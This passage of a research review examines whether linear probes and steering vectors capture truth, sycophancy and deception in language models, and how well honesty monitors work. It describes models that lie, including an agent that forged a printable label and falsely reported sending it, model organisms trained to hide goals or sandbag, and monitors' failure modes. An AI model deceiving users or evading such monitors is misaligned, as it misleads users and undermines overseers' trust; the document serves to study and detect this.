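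In the middle layers, these directions could separate sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, so the activations differed between false and true claims even when the response agreed with both. This supports the view that the model's internal record of truth stays the same when it agrees with a false claim, at least for easy facts. But the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in these datasets, so the researchers presumably supplied the text of most sycophantic examples. The directions could also reflect how unlikely a string such as "18 − 12 = 5" is, rather than whether it is true.

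The low cosine doesn't require a special representation of pleasing the user. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for whether the response agrees with the user and one for whether the user's claim is true:

| Response | Activation |
|---|---|
| Agrees with a true claim | (1, 1) |
| Agrees with a false claim | (1, −1) |
| Rejects a true claim | (−1, 1) |
| Rejects a false claim | (−1, −1) |

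Vennemeyer and colleagues compared each behaviour with all other responses. If the four cases are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is (1, 1) minus the average of the other three rows, which is (4/3, 4/3), and the direction for sycophantic agreement is (4/3, −4/3). Their cosine is 0, even though the model represents only agreement and truth. If the second number were 0 in every row, as it might be in early layers, both directions would be (4/3, 0) and their cosine would be 1. The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is therefore what we would expect if the model first represents agreement and later also represents whether the claim is true.

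Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model with these directions. Averaged over layers, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than about 1 point. This control may be less selective than it appears, because the model already agreed with every true claim before steering, so a vector that simply increased agreement couldn't have raised genuine agreement any further. Some of the selectivity is real, though, since the sycophantic direction still changed its target 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour on harder questions without this ceiling.

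Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used a different vector and got a less selective result. Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". A model that agrees with both sides is following the user. The steering vector was the model's average activation before it disagreed minus its average activation before it agreed. Researchers often use this kind of vector to try to reduce sycophancy.

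Steering reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with correct statements of well-established facts by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed with the two groups about equally often (93% and 96%). A test using only the false version of each fact would not have shown the second drop, because the model hardly ever agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, even before steering.

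Buchan also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct subspaces, which overlapped about half as much as subspaces from random splits of the same data. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. The topics for sycophantic agreement were mostly matters of taste and the others were matters of fact, so the distinct subspaces may reflect that difference rather than two kinds of agreement.

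The two-number example also gives this result. Subtracting the average agreement from the average disagreement gives (−2, 0), which points equally far away from both kinds of agreement. Adding it pushes the model to disagree but doesn't change the number that records truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions contain both numbers, so they can be more selective. The two studies are therefore compatible, although they used different models and layers.

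A vector can affect two properties even when the model represents them separately. Buchan's vector projected almost equally onto the two subspaces but reduced one kind of agreement about six times as much as the other, so the geometry didn't predict the size of the effects either. The same could happen with commitment. A vector meant to stop a model from asserting falsehoods might also make it less willing to assert truths, and researchers would notice only if they tested both.

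### When such a record would count as a belief

Calling an internal record of truth a belief implies more than that a probe can read it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
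- **Coherence:** it respects logic and ignores wording, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when it decides what to say.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it can be misleading when used alone. Researchers need uncontroversial facts to train a probe, and on such facts many other properties coincide with truth. One example from Herrmann and Levinstein is being both true and easy to verify online. Being something a helpful assistant would say would be another such property, and Lampinen and colleagues' first direction turned out to follow something much like it.

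Whether probes treat a statement and its negation coherently can depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly.

The chakra conversation counts against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if truth lies along one line but its direction flips depending on the subject, the model has two ways of reading truth, not one. After that conversation, the factuality direction worked for general facts but was reversed for chakras. They leave open how stable a belief must be within a conversation, since a model may reasonably revise its beliefs given new information. But new information is a poor explanation for scores that swing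 back each time the other side of an argument speaks.

It is hard to tell whether a model uses a representation by looking at an activation from an answer it has already given. Lampinen and colleagues therefore found another direction, at the token just before the answer, and steered Gemma with it. With no earlier conversation, this pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation, the same vector pushed it towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the vector's effect was similar with and without the conversation. A representation can therefore influence what a model says, but its effect can depend on the context.

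Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria, using probes on the model's main activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by its function. But a direction that is consistent across subjects can still change with the role a model plays. In the chakra conversation, Lampinen and colleagues' direction kept ranking answers about general facts correctly but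 came to rank answers about chakras backwards.

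## What do honesty probes measure?

Researchers train honesty probes to detect when a model is being dishonest. Suppose a model has read in a log that the gate is open, but tells a user "The gate is closed" to keep the user inside. The model is trying to mislead the user, it is saying something it represents as false, and the sentence is false. A probe could respond to any of these. They usually occur together, but if somebody has closed the gate since the log was written, the sentence is true even though the model represents it as false and is trying to mislead the user.

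Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model that lies when prompted to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere.

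Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. The same words can be a knowing falsehood from one model and honest from another, as when two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. This definition excludes misleading truths, such as "The gate was closed this morning". Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

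A liar is as committed to a claim as an honest speaker, but the two differ in stance, meaning whether they are trying to be truthful. The standard way to train honesty probes keeps the content fixed and varies the stance, so the probes are still relevant to whether models separate content from what a speaker does with it.

### One true statement, two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers insert the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to both prompts. They discard the activations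 at the last five tokens, so that the remaining text could still become a true or a false statement. They then train a logistic regression on the remaining activations to predict which prompt the model received.

The probe did well on tests quite unlike its training data. It reached AUROCs above 0.96 on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it also often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

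The replies in the two conditions are identical, but the probe can still tell them apart by the instruction, because activations at later tokens carry information from earlier ones. The probe might therefore detect an intention to deceive, or only that the prompt mentioned dishonesty. Wang and colleagues' emotion vectors had the same weakness, because their prompts named the emotions.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says.

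The small effect of the facts is weak evidence for this, because the design nearly guarantees it. Every fact appears under both instructions, so the fact doesn't help a probe predict the instruction. We would also expect the instructions to have a large effect if the probes were responding to the instructions' wording. Better evidence comes from comparing probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and white lies, with probes for seven harmless behaviours, such as joking. The probes for harmless behaviours formed their own cluster, so the deception probes seem to have something in common, although deceptive instructions also share vocabulary.

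Different instructions worked best on different tests. Over ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best kind of deception for each set raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose and tested the probes on the same data. When they chose a probe on one half of a set and tested it on the other, it was still the best of the 16 in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

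The default probe's worst score was 0.374, on questions where models lied about well-known facts under pressure, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two 737 MAX crashes, the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

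### Allies, rivals and a secret

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's training data can push its score below chance, so a score that low does not by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial.

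Suppose the secret is 1, and the code is K for 1 and L for 0. Each trial has four labels:

| Label | Meaning | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Output letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The value the model reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

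Researchers often train a truth probe on cases where the model is expected to be truthful, then apply it where the model might lie. Here, that means training on allies and testing on rivals. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe for either one would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. The training data therefore can't show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Changing the code on each trial rules out the possibility that the probe measures the output letter, but it can't separate truth from the prescribed answer.

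In rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. If the probe follows the prescribed answer, it will rank every rival trial backwards when scored as a truth probe, even if the activations still contain the truth.

The probe's AUROCs for the two labels must therefore also add up to 1. For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the secret is 1, and 0.9 and 0.5 to two where the secret is 0. For truth, only one of the four possible pairs is in the right order (0.6 is above 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the labels swap, so the other three pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs add up to 1 for any set of scores, so we can't learn anything about the model from their sum, and an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

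Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and the model then lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with the secret as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. In other models that reliably lied to rivals after this training, the ally probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056, and the mixed probe scored 1.000.

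In four of the trained models, the cosine between the mixed and ally probe directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed probe isn't just the ally probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. The result shows that a linear probe can still recover the secret. But mixed training used about twice as many examples as well as different labels, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating truth from the prescribed answer.

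Ally probes can work despite aliasing. In two models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training data don't determine what a probe measures, so it has to be tested on cases where the labels disagree.

The main caveat is that the prompt states the secret. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4, so it may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out or believed. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the secret, for example from a prompt that gave the lengths of two queues and said that the value was 1 if the first was shorter. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying unlikely. But no model lied reliably in this version, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has been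 shown only when the prompt states the secret. Steering also gave no sign that the trained Gemma model used the mixed probe's direction, since adding that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Training a new probe for each condition creates a related problem, which also affected Long and colleagues' study of instructed lying. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials for each wording, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe trained on another wording, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the probes, not from the model losing information about what was true.

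### When an instruction to lie is not a lie

Jayabahu extends the argument to instruction pairs. There, the label is "the prompt asked for deception", but a monitor needs to know whether the model lied. If half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, the two labels agree this often:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

In one version of the game, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the label for the instruction matched the label for the model's behaviour in (0.882 + 0.688)/2, or 78.5%, of cases. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, so its two labels always matched, and no test on its responses could show whether a probe had learned to recognise the instruction or the lie.

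These figures apply when the model writes its own answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead inserted true statements, so their training data contained no lies and the instruction label was unrelated to whether a statement was false. In a similar test, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't mention the secret's value. Probes still identified the instruction with an AUROC of at least 0.989, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the games and the wordings were new. A high score on such data shows that a probe can recognise the instruction, but not that it can detect lying. Jayabahu also quotes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' observation that their probe partly responds to whether a scenario involves deception.

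None of this proves that aliasing caused the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported, and Jayabahu doesn't claim it did. Mixed training removes only the ambiguities that the added examples expose. Lampinen and colleagues trained their stricter factuality direction on both ordinary questions and opposite day, and it still reversed during some conversations.

### True and false answers from one character

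von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested honesty probes on role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer 1,486 yes/no questions in short sentences, once as the default assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong. This produced 8,916 responses. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if the character would sincerely believe it.

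In the original conversations, every true answer follows an assistant prompt and every false answer follows a character prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed a true and a false answer after the same character prompt. For example, after "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", the true answer is that the 1969 moon landing was real and the false one is that the government faked it.

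This fixes the context, but the true answer is now out of character. It is less likely than the false one, contradicts the character's beliefs and disobeys the prompt. Three further tests set the correct answer against each of these properties separately:

- **Likelihood:** the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, which makes another wrong answer more likely than a correct one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
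- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong reply, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows how well four of the probes ranked correct answers above wrong ones on Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
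|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe, which follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, fell from 0.862 to slightly below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328. Moving answers into conversations that didn't produce them doesn't fully explain these drops, because the instruction-pair probe still scored 0.819 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt. Under that prompt, the true answer was also the likely one and the one that followed instructions.

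Compliance was the hardest test for the earlier probes. The instruction-pair probe may fail that test because of its training data. A true statement follows an instruction to be honest but disobeys an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe could learn to associate disobedience with deception. Discarding the last five tokens should weaken this association, but the model may still predict that the statement will end truthfully.

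A probe can respond to truth and still get a very low compliance score. Suppose it outputs truth + 2 × obedience, where each is 1 or −1. In square-bracket cases like the one above, the correct answer disobeys and gets 1 − 2 = −1, while the wrong answer obeys and gets −1 + 2 = 1, so the AUROC is 0. If both answers were equally obedient, the same probe would always rank the correct one higher.

The researchers trained the repaired probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, including negated statements. They also used questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer was yes. They inserted both answers and labelled each by whether it was correct. Like the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, these examples separate truth from the answer that the prompt calls for.

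The perfect compliance score is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The result on characters is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no characters. The added questions explain only part of that result. An earlier probe that read the last token of plain statements scored 0.607 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Reading the marker at the end of the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.898. Putting the training statements in a chat format lowered it slightly, to 0.885, and adding the wrong-answer instructions raised it to 0.975. On the compliance test, the first two changes barely helped, while the instructions raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

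On the two Gemma models, the repaired probe scored 0.900 and 0.988 with the shared character prompt. It did worst on fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC was 0.892 in Llama and only 0.693 in Gemma 3. This may be because models represent facts about a well-known fictional world much like facts about the real one, as Ying and colleagues' results suggested.

The models generated the false answers themselves, whereas the study of Darwin and other personas supplied the claims. The result therefore strengthens that study's finding that a model can represent the truth while playing a character who denies it. But each conversation had only one question and answer, so the experiment doesn't test the longer conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues found reversals.

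The researchers discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the correct answer in the test is always the one the assistant would normally give. Jayabahu argues that the scores therefore still can't show which of the two the repaired probe tracks. A monitor for lies would need to track what the assistant would normally say, since a model that repeats a sincere mistake isn't lying.

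### Deception in the context or in the answer

A probe can appear good or bad depending on whether the test varies the context or the answer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B using instruction pairs and applied them to two sets of scenarios.

In the first set, AI Liar, the model gives the same answer to the same question in both versions of a scenario, and only the background information makes the answer honest or deceptive. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. In the second set, Roleplaying, a character has a reason to lie. The scenario and question stay the same, and the answer varies between honest and deceptive. The best probe scored 0.706.

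Bajwa and Poesio describe deception as defined by context in the first set and by content in the second. A probe can succeed on the first set by detecting a situation that calls for deception, which is also what it learns to do from instruction pairs. In the second set, the context is the same for both answers, so the probe has to respond to the content of the answer. The results suggest that these probes mainly detect stance, or at least a context that suggests a deceptive stance, and capture much less information about truth.

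Model size is another possible explanation, and Bajwa and Poesio consider it the most likely reason for the gap. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in Llama 3.3 70B. But a larger model isn't always enough, because von Klinski and colleagues' instruction-pair probe scored 0.438 on the same model. Their characters were set up so that the model followed its instructions by answering falsely, which may be harder for a probe to detect than a lie from a character who merely has a reason to lie.

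Probes trained on different answers to the same prompt should be better at detecting truth, since the context is the same for every answer. Of the earlier probes in von Klinski and colleagues' study, the one trained this way was the most reliable with a shared character prompt, scoring 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 on the three models. But its training replies either repeated or contradicted facts in the prompt, so it may partly detect agreement with the prompt. Training on true and false statements wasn't enough by itself, as the second probe in the table scored 0.885 on Llama but 0.215 on Gemma 4.

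*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a similar difference in Llama 3.1 70B. In one set of conversations, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive; in the other, the scenario only gave it a reason to deceive, and it sometimes lied. A probe trained on these spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Before the model began its reply, a probe could barely predict whether it would lie spontaneously (0.604). A probe trained on spontaneous lies therefore had to use the reply, whereas one trained on instructed lies could rely on the instruction. Luikham also suggests that the less certain labels for spontaneous lies may have kept the probe from depending on features of one setting.

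Some lies use exactly the same words as honest replies, and no instruction reveals that they are lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that said "I do not know the answer", sometimes truthfully and sometimes about hazardous questions they could answer. They built difference-in-means directions for stance from honest and deceptive characters. When the wording was identical, the three main stance directions separated lies from honest denials no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, though one did better than random in Mistral. Across replies with different wording, the directions mostly tracked whether the model denied knowing something.

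Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They inserted the same denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. The direction may partly reflect the kind of question, because a classifier that read only the text distinguished the two kinds of training question 95% of the time. With more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and a new direction built from them still met all 11 criteria that the researchers had set in advance.

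## Could a monitor catch dishonesty by comparing what a model asserts with what it represents as true?

Suppose a model reads in a log that the gate is open, then tells a user, "The gate is closed." If the model represents commitment separately from content, a monitor could measure both how firmly the model asserts that the gate is closed and whether it represents this as true. The monitor would then flag a mismatch. This would work without anyone checking the gate, which matters because users often can't check what a model tells them.

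### What two readouts can tell apart

Suppose both readouts run from −1 to 1. For commitment, 1 is a firm assertion, 0 is no commitment and −1 is a firm denial. For truth, 1 means the model represents the claim as true, −1 means it represents the claim as false, and 0 means it does neither. The scores in the table below are invented. The model writes "The gate is closed" except where the table shows different wording.

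| Case | Situation | Commitment in the wording | Truth | Can two readouts identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The log shows the gate open | 0.9 | −0.9 | Only if fiction and quotation are impossible |
| Honest error | The log shows the gate closed but is out of date | 0.9 | 0.9 | No, it looks like a correct statement |
| Bluff | The model has no information about the gate | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
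| Needless hedge | The log shows the gate closed, and the model writes "The gate might be closed" | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Fiction | The log shows the gate open, and a guard says the line in a story the user requested | 0.9 | −0.9 | No, this needs a readout of force |
| Quotation | The log shows the gate open, and the model writes "Casey says the gate is closed" | 0.9 | −0.9 | No, this needs a readout of whose claim it is |

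An honesty monitor should leave honest errors to fact-checking. It also needs both scores, not just the gap between them, because the size of the gap doesn't show whether the model is overstating or understating what it has grounds for. The gap is 0.9 for the bluff, which overstates, and 0.7 for the needless hedge, which understates.

To catch bluffs, a monitor needs a truth readout that reliably identifies claims the model represents as neither true nor false. The two-way probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested often could not do this, so they could mistake a bluff about an invented place for a lie or an honest statement. A measure of the model's internal confidence could help. Ji and colleagues used one alongside verbal uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which is close to detecting bluffs.

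The guard's line contains no hedge, so a readout trained on wording would score it as firm, just as it would score a lie. A force readout would have to detect that the model is telling a story. The quotation can be a lie if Casey never said it, so the monitor would have to score the claim that Casey said it separately from what Casey is quoted as saying.

Researchers must also decide whose beliefs count when a model role-plays. von Klinski and colleagues measured lies against the default assistant's beliefs because a false answer exposes users to the same content whatever the model's reason for giving it. That standard makes more sense when the user doesn't know the chatbot is playing a character than when the user asked for a story. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play makes deception much easier to induce, so test sets may contain many of these unclear cases.

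Such a monitor would miss misleading truths and falsehoods that the model itself accepts, because in both cases the assertion matches what the model represents as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that give hostile responses. One of them, the "fanatic", also generates rationalisations for its responses. An intent probe clearly distinguished the other model from the baseline, but not the fanatic. The paper's explanation is that the fanatic's rationalisations lack the internal conflict that such probes rely on.

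### Comparing claims with beliefs

The closest published version of the two-readout idea measures belief from a model's answers instead of its activations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked models multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of an answer as the model's belief. They then compared these beliefs with what the models claimed:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

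An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and the sign of the correlation shows whether the model is sincere or systematically says the opposite of what it believes. An index near 1 means its claims are unrelated to its beliefs, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

In one test, a shopping assistant's prompt stated that a product had a feature, stated that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, made Llama 3 8B claim more often that the feature was present. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the prompt gave no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it stated that the feature was missing. Liang and colleagues attributed the change mostly to the model no longer reporting the truth, rather than no longer representing it.

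The index describes a set of claims, so it can't identify individual lies. Suppose a model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, then asserts the first and third and denies the other two. The correlation is 0 and the index is 1, which suggests indifference to the truth. But the model has denied one claim it considers likely and asserted one it considers unlikely, and a monitor that compared each response with the model's probability for that claim would flag both. Similarly, in the shopping test, claiming that a product has a feature is a lie if the model represents the feature as missing and a bluff if it has no information about it.

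### Probing one model with another's transcripts

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested activation probes on realistic office and household tasks. AI agents worked in simulated email, shopping and music applications under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model reported the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher on task completion.

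A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive runs involved falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. That definition doesn't require evidence that the agent represented the claim as false, so it can include bluffs and careless errors as well as lies.

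The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other transcripts from Gemini models. With a threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 21 of the 37 deceptive transcripts (56.8%), though with so few transcripts the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 71%. It caught 18.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate and all of them at 5%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught only 35.9% at the 2% setting.

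A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch few deceptive transcripts, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor has to use a strict one. If every deceptive transcript scored higher than 97.9% of the honest ones but lower than the other 2.1%, the AUROC would be 0.979, yet a monitor with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms would catch none of them.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues replayed the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to GLM's activations. The probes therefore measured how GLM represented a report that Gemini had written. GLM could represent a mismatch between "all threads deleted" and an earlier error message without access to what Gemini represented as true. This method is useful for monitoring closed models, whose activations outsiders can't obtain, but it is effectively an efficient way of checking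 the text. It can't reveal a lie if nothing in the transcript casts doubt on it, and the results are little evidence that a probe can read a speaker's own commitment or beliefs.

### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

Testing whether a probe can read the speaker's own state requires models known to believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven existing families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny something may have learned to produce the denial without believing the opposite.

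They therefore trained 13 model organisms that reason in text before answering. In one case, the model's reasoning states that the user is female, but its answer denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine form "allée". The two gender models built on Qwen 3.6 27B relied on the trained gender in an average of 78% of such cases, compared with 60% for those built on Qwen 3.5 27B.

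The table gives median balanced accuracy for four detectors on prompted lies and on lies from these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
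| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. They describe this as a kind of circularity, in which the lies available for testing are ones that some method can detect, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection.

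Part of the probes' drop came from badly placed thresholds. The instruction probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. Thresholds also affected earlier results. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in the Roleplaying scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

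Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They trained larger probes, which combine many layers and tokens, on about 153,000 varied transcripts. In nearly all the training lies, the model contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. The probes still detected false denials of hidden goals with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight models. The scores were 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model trained to deliberately do badly at maths.

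In the most informative comparison, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A model that only read the transcripts could not have done this. The result could partly reflect one model's extra training on the topic of its goal, but another experiment makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. In that experiment, a model promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers and flagged 2% of the same denials to free users.

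Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users in that experiment may not "believe" it has the goal, so an audit that never triggered the enterprise persona would probably miss the goal. The probes also did not clearly outperform asking the model directly. Across the eight models, a simple score based on how likely the model was to admit lying had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

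Each of these probes learns to output one score for lying rather than comparing two separate readouts. This makes it hard to tell whether a false alarm came from a story, a quotation or a mistaken estimate of what the model represents as true.

### What happens when lies are rare

Suppose one case in 1,000 is dishonest and a monitor performs like the AgentDecept falsification probe, which catches 56.8% of dishonest cases when set to wrongly flag 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 cases, the monitor would correctly flag about 57 of the 100 dishonest ones and wrongly flag about 2,000 of the 99,900 honest ones.

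| False alarm rate | Catch rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

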